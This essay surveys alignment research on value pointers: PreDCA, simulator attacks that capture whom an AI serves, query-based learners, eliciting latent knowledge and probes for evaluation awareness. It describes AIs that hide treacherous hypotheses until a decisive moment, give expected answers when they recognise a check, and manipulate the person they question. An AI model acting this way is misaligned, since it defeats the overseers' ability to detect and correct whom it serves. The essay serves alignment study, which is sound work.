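Cartesian agents have no reason to agree, as the story of the Holy One and the milkmaid illustrates. Without bridge rules, a change of viewpoint doesn't change the probabilities. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI indefinitely must also contain a detailed simulation of the user, so the user should find the simulation hypothesis as plausible as the AI does.

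If the conjecture is true, the AI will end up with hypotheses that contain the user, connect the user closely to the AI and are compatible with what the user should believe. An attacker can then enter the AI's beliefs only through a hypothesis that the user should also accept. Kosoy imagines discovering that an otherwise unexplained physical constant has the value simulators tend to prefer. It would then be rational for both the AI and the user to take simulators seriously.

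The argument also addresses the counterfeit human, a person at the terminal who has the attacker's values. A user with ordinary human values can be wrong about whether she is in a simulation, but she has good evidence that she isn't secretly working for the simulators. She should therefore reject the hypothesis that she is a counterfeit, and if the AI agrees with her, it will reject it too.

That step depends heavily on each agent seeing what the other sees. The user can read everything the AI displays, but her evidence about her own motives is in her head. Kosoy asks whether the AI's sensors could measure every nerve signal from the user's brain, but only as a difficulty for detecting the user. If they can't, the AI's only evidence of what she values is what she says, and a counterfeit user would say the same things.

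Kosoy points out two further difficulties. A simulation might contain only a rough model of the user, which may not qualify as an agent. And if the theorem requires similar utility functions, the argument risks becoming circular, because the AI would need to share the user's values before the theorem could guarantee that it comes to share them. She hopes this can be resolved as it is for certain programs in the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs can succeed. In the discussion of Xu's essay, she said she didn't yet have an exact statement of the theorem her argument needs. That theorem would also apply only to users who reason as the theory prescribes, which real users don't.

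### Whether an attacker can become the closest agent

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* led to an exchange about the threshold test. The critic suggested that simulators might put themselves inside the threshold and push the real user out, leaving only themselves.

Kosoy replied that they couldn't. The simulation must reproduce everything the AI would see in the ordinary world, or the AI's observations would refute it. It therefore has to compute how the AI and the user respond to each other, so the loop between them can't become looser.

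The critic answered that this is strictly true only for an AI that knows every detail of its surroundings. A simulator could delay influence by making microscopic changes where the AI is still uncertain, such as inside the user's brain. Kosoy said a small delay would still leave the user inside the threshold. That seems right if the designers leave a generous margin, since a delay long enough to matter would be noticeable in the conversation.

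Kosoy was more concerned about simulations with a coarse model of the user. If the attackers compute only enough of the person to produce the right keystrokes, the AI may find no agent at the terminal. It would discard a hypothesis with no user, but if an attacker is in the loop, the attacker could be the only candidate for the user. Kosoy suggested defining a coarse-grained agent and letting it count as a candidate. Alternatively, anything that imitates an agent well enough might itself be an agent with similar values. The compact reasoner, which estimates what a person would type without simulating a planet, raises this problem in an extreme form.

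The critic also doubted that the theory detects running programs at all. Suppose one program tries to prove a set of axioms consistent and another tries to prove it inconsistent. If one succeeds, the other can't, so a universe that runs only one of them contains information about both. The bridge transform would treat the absent program's output as a physical fact. This could lead to phantom people. If the absent program simulates a person who cries out only if the axioms turn out to be inconsistent, the universe contains the answer to whether that person cried out, although nobody simulated them.

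Kosoy answered that a person has far more than one output. If the universe really runs a simulated human, it contains information about everything that human does along the way, while a universe that runs only the other program doesn't. This deals with the phantom person, but the critic is right that the test finds which outputs the universe has information about, and that running a program is only one way to produce such information.

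### A vast search and the hope of a theorem

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* mainly objects that the AI must still search an enormous space of hypotheses, including attackers who can resemble humans as closely as the search allows. A rough model of human psychology would not stop them. PreDCA might only have moved the hardest part of alignment, finding a safe design among countless dangerous ones, into the AI's search for hypotheses.

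In reply, Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where a proof can show that a protocol is immune to a vast number of possible attacks without checking each one. She hopes to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of this kind, or at least a well-supported conjecture.

The comparison shows that variety alone doesn't rule out a guarantee. But cryptographers usually assume that the attacker has limited computing power, and they can say exactly what the attacker must not learn. The simulators in S may have far more computing power than the AI, and nobody has an exact definition of a malign hypothesis. An agreement theorem would not need that definition, which is a good reason to prefer it to a better filter.

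The critic also asked about hostile processes outside the hypotheses. A real AI can't check every hypothesis, so it will use shortcuts to update its beliefs. An agent with its own goals could emerge in those shortcuts and steer the AI toward hypotheses that suit it. Kosoy answered that she would use only an updating algorithm with a mathematical guarantee, proved or at least conjectured, that it converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. Some simpler learning algorithms have such guarantees. Another commenter objected that this assumes away the problem most people mean when they worry about hostile processes inside an AI.

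The guarantee must also be weaker than it sounds. According to a separate set of notes on learning in this theory, an AI can't in general learn which physical hypothesis is true, because the world contains traps, meaning mistakes that can't be undone. It can learn facts about computable mathematics if it has enough computing power and running computations has no harmful side effects. Serving the wrong maker may well be a trap, since the AI could hand over everything it controls before discovering the error.

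### Worlds worse than nothing

The bridge transform can never establish that a program isn't running, so the theory only allows the AI to have values under which running more programs never makes things worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. If an agent cares only about being in a red room or a green room, having both experiences must be at least as good as having one, and having neither must be the worst case. An AI that follows the principle regards the destruction of everything as the worst possible outcome, and thinks that adding a separate world, even one full of misery, can never do net harm.

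Most people think some lives and worlds would be worse than nothing, so an AI that infers their values under this restriction will get that part wrong. An accidental benefit is that simulators couldn't sway such an AI by threatening to create a hell, though they could still threaten to destroy something it valued.

Kosoy and Appel think the damage might be limited in practice. The AI would choose wrongly if its only options were destruction and something worse, but by then something else would probably have gone terribly wrong. It might also choose wrongly if it made several separate worlds, some good and some bad, but it would usually have no incentive to do so. They suggest several ways to resolve the problem: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may contain a mistake, or a preference for death may really be a belief that something follows it. They also consider accepting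 the principle. The critic expected that fixing this would take a breakthrough, because the restriction comes from the theory's basic structure.

Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after it appeared and still considered this the strongest objection. She said that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She had made little progress on the theory's open problems that year but had found no new ones, and she considered PreDCA the most promising approach to alignment she knew.

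### Makers the AI no longer obeys

Kosoy herself lists weaknesses of PreDCA. The definition of a precursor may have major conceptual holes, which only more mathematics can rule out. The cases of two independent groups of simulators and of slightly altered replicas suggest that this worry is justified. She also has no concrete plan for the classifier, which will need knowledge from outside computer science. The threshold test reduces what the classifier has to do, and the agreement theorem would make the classifier unnecessary, but the theorem is the least developed part of the proposal.

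Her remaining concern is that once the AI is confident that it has correctly detected and classified its precursors, it will defer to its users only as far as the utility function it has inferred requires. If that function is right, it will probably favor leaving many decisions to future people. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* warns that the result would still permanently affect the future, because the AI has to infer the function from messy human behavior and may mistake one civilization's habits for its values. If the AI has identified the wrong precursor, it will give the users' objections only as much weight as the attacker's values require.

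Kosoy doubts that anyone has defined corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, well enough for a design to achieve it. But she thinks PreDCA could incorporate her "Hippocratic principle", which is meant to prevent catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. She also hopes for powerful interpretability tools that let people examine what an AI believes. While designers can still switch the AI off, they could use these tools to see which agents it takes to be its makers.

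## Human checks on whom the pointer picks out

To catch a captured pointer in time, designers would have to check the rule that resolves the pointer, the AI's belief about which hypothesis is true, and the individual the AI picks out. They would need to check all three because any one can be wrong while the others look fine.

Suppose the pointer is "the person who started this program" and an invented researcher, Ortiz, started it. The rule takes a description of a world and returns a person. Even with a perfect rule, an AI will serve an attacker if it applies the rule to S. An AI that correctly believes W will still serve the wrong person if its rule returns the technician who plugged in the machine. If designers ask the AI whom it serves, the answer "Ortiz" is not very informative, because the counterfeit human in S is also named Ortiz.

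### What testing can't settle

By definition, S gives every observation up to some moment the same probability as W does. Any check that Ortiz performs before then, whether it is an interview or an inspection of the laboratory, reaches the AI as an observation c. By Bayes' rule,

P(S | c) / P(W | c) = [P(S) / P(W)] · [P(c | S) / P(c | W)]

The last fraction equals 1, so the check doesn't change the odds. If S starts out a million times as probable as W, it is still a million times as probable after ten thousand checks. A simulated Ortiz who questions a simulated AI hears the same answers and writes the same report as the real Ortiz, so neither can use the AI to find out which one she is.

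A check could help if its result were hard to fake, such as the outcome of an experiment that takes enormous computation to simulate. S would then lose weight under a prior that penalizes computation, but not under the universal prior. Attackers who can simulate a laboratory may also find one more experiment little extra work.

The designers can choose their checks for the case where W is true without knowing which world they are in, because a counterfeit's approval doesn't affect anything they care about if S is true. If W is true, they want to know that the AI picks out the right person and refuses to act on S. An updateless AI similarly chooses its policy for the copy whose decision matters most.

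The designers can examine the rule without knowing whether they are in a simulation, because what a program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. The simulated Ortiz and the real one get the same correct result. The designers could describe small artificial worlds, some with a simulator and some without, and check whom the rule picks out in each. For instance, PreDCA's classifier should reject a world whose simulator runs the AI and keep one with a distant civilization that never interfered. But a rule that handles a hundred artificial worlds correctly may still fail on a hypothesis in which the attackers have studied the rule and looked for a case it gets wrong.

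If the AI has explicit probabilities, the designers can also read them and decline to launch an AI that gives S a million times the probability of W. This keeps an AI that would act on S from getting any power in W, though it gives the designers no evidence against S.

### Asking when hypotheses disagree

Advance tests can't expose a hypothesis that matches W until the decisive moment, but asking a person at that moment can. If the AI is in W, the person at the terminal is real, and her answer will contradict S as soon as S predicts a different one. The AI has to notice that W and S predict different answers and ask her before it acts.

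*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learning called KWIK. For each input in a series, the learner must either predict the output or answer "I don't know", in which case it sees the correct output. An adversary may choose both the inputs and the rule behind the outputs. A single inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below a preset limit. The number of times the learner can say "I don't know" must also be bounded.

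The simplest general method assumes a finite list of hypotheses and error-free answers. When all the remaining hypotheses agree, the learner makes the prediction they share. Otherwise it asks for the answer and removes every hypothesis that predicted wrongly. Each question removes at least one hypothesis, so a list of n hypotheses needs at most n − 1 questions. In an example from the paper, a bar has one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the owner wants to predict which groups will fight. With 20 patrons there are over a million possible groups but only 380 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to see at most 379 outcomes.

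The table applies this method to four invented hypotheses about Ortiz. One predicts that she always saves money, another that she always saves time.

| Question | W | Saves money | Saves time | S | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheaper sensor? | No | Yes | No | No | The AI asks, and Ortiz says no |
| Skip the second test run? | No | Removed | Yes | No | The AI asks, and Ortiz says no |
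| A thousand routine questions | Same as S | Removed | Removed | Same as W | The AI doesn't ask |
| Give the AI permanent control of the laboratory? | No | Removed | Removed | Yes | The AI asks, and Ortiz says no |

The AI needs three questions to remove three wrong hypotheses. If S had predicted a different answer about the sensor, the attackers would have lost all their influence because of a minor purchase. They do better if they match W on every routine question and disagree only on the decision that matters most. This still fails if the AI asks about that decision and waits for the reply, so the attackers can succeed only if the AI has stopped asking by then or the disagreement never shows up in an answer.

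Asking humans is an old idea in alignment research. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's 2017 talk on that agenda, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, covers KWIK learning under "inductive ambiguity identification", which means noticing that the examples seen so far fit more than one rule.

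### An imitator that asks for help

Real people are inconsistent, so one unexpected answer shouldn't remove a hypothesis for good. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner for people who act partly at random. It tries to do what a human demonstrator would do, and keeps a probability for each of its models of the demonstrator. At each step it

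1. ranks the models by probability and keeps those at the top (a model stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every model ranked above it)
2. gives each action the lowest probability that any of these top models gives it
3. chooses an action with those probabilities, and uses whatever probability is left over to let the demonstrator choose instead.

Suppose two models are left. One assigns probability 0.9 to Ortiz refusing a request and 0.1 to Ortiz asking for details. The other assigns 0.2 to refusing, 0.1 to asking for details and 0.7 to approving. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it refuses 20% of the time, asks for details 10% of the time and never approves the request by itself. It hands the decision to Ortiz the remaining 70% of the time. In general, as long as the true model is among the top ones,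 the imitator is never more likely to take an action by itself than the demonstrator would be.

Let w be the prior probability of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that this model stays among the top ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that the expected sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking is finite, so its questions must become rarer. Their main theorem concerns events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had made every choice. If such an event has probability p over t steps, then its probability with the imitator in charge, while the true model remains among the top ones, is at most about

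t²s / (ln(t²s / 27p))³, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

and |A| is the number of possible actions. The bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With invented values of w = 0.001, α = 0.00001, two actions and 1,000 steps, it is greater than 1, and so rules out nothing, unless p is less than one in a number with more than 100 million digits. Cohen thinks much tighter bounds are possible.

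The imitator did far better than this in a small simulation, in which it took over for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It started with 531,441 models of the agent. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, which was roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. However, none of the models was trying to mislead it.

Cohen and colleagues consider two requirements the main weaknesses of their results. The true demonstrator must be among the models, which they think is unrealistic in many settings, and the designers must choose α well below w without knowing w. The main theorem also requires the environment to respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it.

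Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. One attraction of imitation is that it needs no value pointer, because the AI only has to predict what Ortiz does. But the AI then does nothing Ortiz wouldn't think of doing, and designers use a pointer because they want an AI that can serve people's values in ways people couldn't.

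### How many questions attackers can force

When Cohen presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Christiano replied with a hard case. An AI faces N decisions and has N hypotheses about a person, only one of them correct. On one decision, which the AI can't identify in advance, all the wrong hypotheses favor the same catastrophic action. On every other decision, one wrong hypothesis raises a false alarm about the right action. The AI has to ask every time, so the number of questions can grow in proportion to 1/w. If W takes 400 bits to describe, the AI could need 2^400 questions.

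Cohen agreed about the worst case but thought it unrealistic at the start of learning. Most wrong models will fail on the first things the AI sees, so each early answer removes a large share of them. The AI has to ask more questions later, when the remaining wrong models all predict well and each plans to betray the AI at a different time. The number of questions then depends on how much weight these models have compared with the true model.

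Kosoy proposed a rule that makes this explicit, for yes-or-no questions and a person who always answers the same way. Let δ be a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis and ε an upper limit on the total weight of all malign ones. The AI acts without asking only if no remaining hypothesis disagrees, or if one answer leads the other by more than ε, because the malign hypotheses together couldn't have produced so large a lead. Early on, each question halves the total weight that remains. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The number of questions is then roughly

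log(1/ε) + ε/δ

In the running example, the simulator hypotheses outweigh W by about a million to one. If they are a million separate hypotheses, each with the same weight as W and its own moment of betrayal, a person might have to answer about a million questions. At one a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, that would take more than eight years. But as Cohen pointed out, one question is enough to stop a single hypothesis with a million times W's weight.

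Christiano thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, which would make the method useless. If the AI's models are a trillion bits long, he argued, it would not be surprising for the shortest honest one to be 100 bits longer than the shortest treacherous one. Kosoy had expected the ratio to be small unless we really are in a simulation. She changed her mind because a simulator hypothesis also explains why the AI finds itself at a decision worth attacking, so the hypothesis needs a shorter bridge rule. She proposed a prior with a large fixed allowance for bridge rules, so that hypotheses gain nothing from having short ones. Christiano worried that attackers could exploit any flaw in a hand-written prior. He preferred an AI that reasons as well as the attackers inside its hypotheses, and therefore notices whatever they notice.

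They also disagreed about when attackers would strike. Cohen expected them to crowd into the few most important moments, where one question to the humans would remove many of them at once. Spreading out to exhaust the humans would help the attackers as a group, but no single attacker benefits from choosing a worse moment to help the others. Christiano answered that a crowded moment is a bad choice even for a selfish attacker, since the AI will notice the disagreement and ask. He seems to be right about attackers who can predict when the AI will ask, though they have to give up the moments they would most like to use.

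### Disagreements that no answer reveals

All of these counts concern predictions of what a person will do, and the hypotheses may agree on those predictions even when the pointer has been captured. Suppose the AI asks Ortiz whether it may take control of the laboratory. W predicts that she will refuse. S can predict this too, since a convincing counterfeit of her would refuse, but in S the AI's real makers are the simulators, and they want it to go ahead. Her refusal is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it rules out neither. The AI would learn nothing by repeating the question, so KWIK's bound on the number of questions no longer helps.

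Ortiz's answer is still useful if the AI treats it as a decision instead of as evidence. The AI could act by itself only when an action is acceptable under the values it finds in every leading hypothesis, and otherwise do what Ortiz chooses. In W, the real Ortiz would then decide even if the AI thought she was almost certainly a counterfeit. The drawback is that if the attackers' values conflict with hers on every useful action, the AI has to refer every useful action to her, and she can never stop making these decisions.

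In the comments on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, one commenter proposed learning only a teacher's instrumental goals, which would leave the AI more to do. The AI would help Ortiz only with near-term aims, such as money and working equipment, over a period (say 30 days) in which W and S predict nearly the same behavior. The commenter argued that such periods should exist because each observed disagreement counts against the malicious hypothesis, so it can't disagree with the correct one all the time. The commenter thought such a procedure could plausibly learn these goals, but didn't offer a proof.

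W and S can predict the same behavior but attribute it to different goals. If Ortiz locks the server room every night, W might attribute this to fear of thieves, and S to a wish to keep other people from examining the AI. An AI that infers her goals from her behavior could then help with the wrong one, even within the 30 days. Money and equipment also have to serve some final purpose eventually. Using the limited AI to design a better successor would postpone the question of whose purpose that is, and would settle it only if the successor didn't depend on the same pointer.

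### Getting the AI to report what it believes

Designers who can't detect capture in a person's answers might look for it inside the AI. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is really happening. The model may contain information about the tampering, since it needs this to predict the images, and the problem is to get the model to report it. For a value pointer, the corresponding information is whom the AI identifies as its maker.

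The obvious approach is to train the AI to answer questions by rewarding correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) contrasts two results this could produce, a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The difficulty is that the training rewards both equally if the judge is right about every training question.

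Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the AI's own model of the world. If the people or programs that grade the answers make mistakes during training, and the AI can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every AI that gets the best possible grades is dishonest, because it gives the answers the graders believe. If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable AIs may still produce one that imitates the graders. In one of their examples, an AI learns from an engineer's correct labels to say whether code works, but the training does not determine what it will say about code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

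Questions about makers are an especially bad case of this. The correct answer in training is always what Ortiz already believes, that she and her colleagues made the AI. An honest AI that believes W gives this answer, and so does an AI that believes S and has learned to say what she expects to hear. To train an AI to answer honestly rather than say what she expects, the designers would need examples in which an AI believes S and they know that it does.

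Friedl and colleagues proved their result for training that depends only on how the AI behaves, and they name feedback from interpretability tools as a direction for further work. They also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. The question "Who made you?" doesn't meet that condition if the AI takes it to refer to something the developers have never thought of.

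### What a readable referent would look like

To check whom the AI serves, the designers would need to know each leading hypothesis's probability, the agent that the rule picks out in that world, and the chain of causes through which this agent produced the AI. Under W, the agent might be a woman in a certain room who pressed a certain key, while under S it might be something outside the room that computes both the room and the woman.

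The people checking the AI would also have to confirm that it acts on the record they are reading. In principle, they could edit its internal record of what Ortiz wants, changing nothing else, and see whether its plans change. They could then repeat this for every other agent in its model of the world. If its plans changed only when they edited the wishes of something outside the room, the AI would be serving that thing, whatever it had told them. This test requires a model in which people can find Ortiz, her wishes and their effect on the AI's plans.

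Researchers can already detect whether a language model represents its input as a test or as ordinary use, which is a much simpler belief about its situation. The usual tool is a linear probe, a formula that turns the model's internal activity into a single score. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to build one. The experimenters run the model on pairs of artificial prompts, one suggesting testing and the other deployment, record its activity at each layer and take the average difference between the two groups. They then score new labelled prompts by how far the model's activity points in the direction of that difference.

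*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the probes for all six models scored above 0.7 AUROC at their best layer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so guessing would give 0.5. A comparison with a random probe indicated that the result was not just a general property of the models' activity. Some separation between the two kinds of prompt was present before fine-tuning on example answers, and it increased considerably afterwards. The researchers also graded 3,000 samples from each model for whether it said it was being evaluated. Models with a clearer internal distinction tended to say so more often.

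*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that even a probe trained on a simple yes-or-no question about being in a test generalized well to other material. It concludes that models may easily recognize current tests for deception as artificial. This could also undermine checks on a pointer, because an AI that recognizes the check can give the expected answer.

These results fall far short of verifying a referent. A score of 0.7 means that the probe puts three pairs in ten in the wrong order, and a model that is sure it is being tested may have no view about who made it. The experimenters could also label every prompt in advance, but nobody can label an AI's private belief about its makers. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) cautions that an accurate probe shows only that people can decode the information, not that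 the model uses it. Its experiments contrast school math problems with real user conversations, which a probe might distinguish by format alone.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a newer, more flexible tool called "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about a model's internal activity. It also describes AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors for testing such methods. Designers could ask an activation oracle whom a model takes to be its maker. But the oracle also learned from examples, so it might report what its trainers would expect to find. Designers can check an oracle's answers on AuditBench because its builders know what they implanted. The builders could extend this to pointers by training a model to serve an invented maker and testing whether auditors find out. Success would be encouraging,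 but an implanted belief may be much easier to find than one that an AI reached by reasoning about simulators.

### What checking costs

Asking takes a great deal of human time, partly because a KWIK learner, which may never guess, learns slowly. Suppose a rule depends on some unknown subset of 60 yes-or-no conditions all being true. A learner that may guess "false" when unsure makes at most 61 mistakes, but Li and colleagues show that a KWIK learner may need on the order of a billion questions. Answers also vary randomly, so their method needs about 26,500 answers to estimate how often someone says yes to a single question to within one percentage point with 99% confidence.

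The AI may also ask the important questions too late. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that has learned about human happiness from examples and looks for ambiguities to ask about. It might spend a week asking whether the people need to be at a certain elevation, and ask whether they need brains only after the programmers have lost interest. The AI can't tell that "Is this person a counterfeit?" is more important than a question about elevation unless it already has some idea of what matters to the people it is asking.

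Waiting for an answer isn't always safe. Kosoy's rule assumes that asking can never make a safe action unsafe, an assumption she said people should question. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano worried that many careful AIs might stop to ask at once. If they were running power stations or defending computer networks, attackers could do damage just by causing the disagreement, even if they never got the action they wanted. He also expected fast algorithms to run only one hypothesis most of the time. An AI that runs enough hypotheses to notice every disagreement could need ε/δ times as much computation.

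The person answering may also be open to persuasion. If an AI that believes S writes its own questions, it can choose the wording and evidence most likely to get a yes from Ortiz. W, which describes her accurately, will then also predict a yes, so the two predictions match and the AI has no reason to ask. KWIK treats every answer as correct, and the imitator's guarantee compares its behavior with whatever the demonstrator would do, regardless of what led her to do it. An imitator is safer here because it sends Ortiz a manipulative message only if it thinks she might have written one herself. An AI that pursues the values it has inferred lacks this restraint. Somebody else could write the questions, but they would need to understand the decision well enough to describe it fairly.

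Some mistakes can't be corrected once the questions stop. Under the simple elimination method, one mistake by Ortiz permanently removes W. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues can restore a dropped model, but it updates its models only when the demonstrator chooses an action. If the true model drops out of the top group and the remaining models agree, the imitator doesn't ask, so it never gets the answer that would bring the true model back. With the earlier values of w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the chance of the true model ever dropping out is at most 1%. Making α ten times smaller reduces this limit to 0.1%, but it also makes the bound on asking a thousand times larger.

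The imitator's training never ends in theory, but an organization that has paid people to stand by for ten years without a single important disagreement will be tempted to send them home. A simulator hypothesis that matches W for all ten years will have given the organization no reason to keep them.
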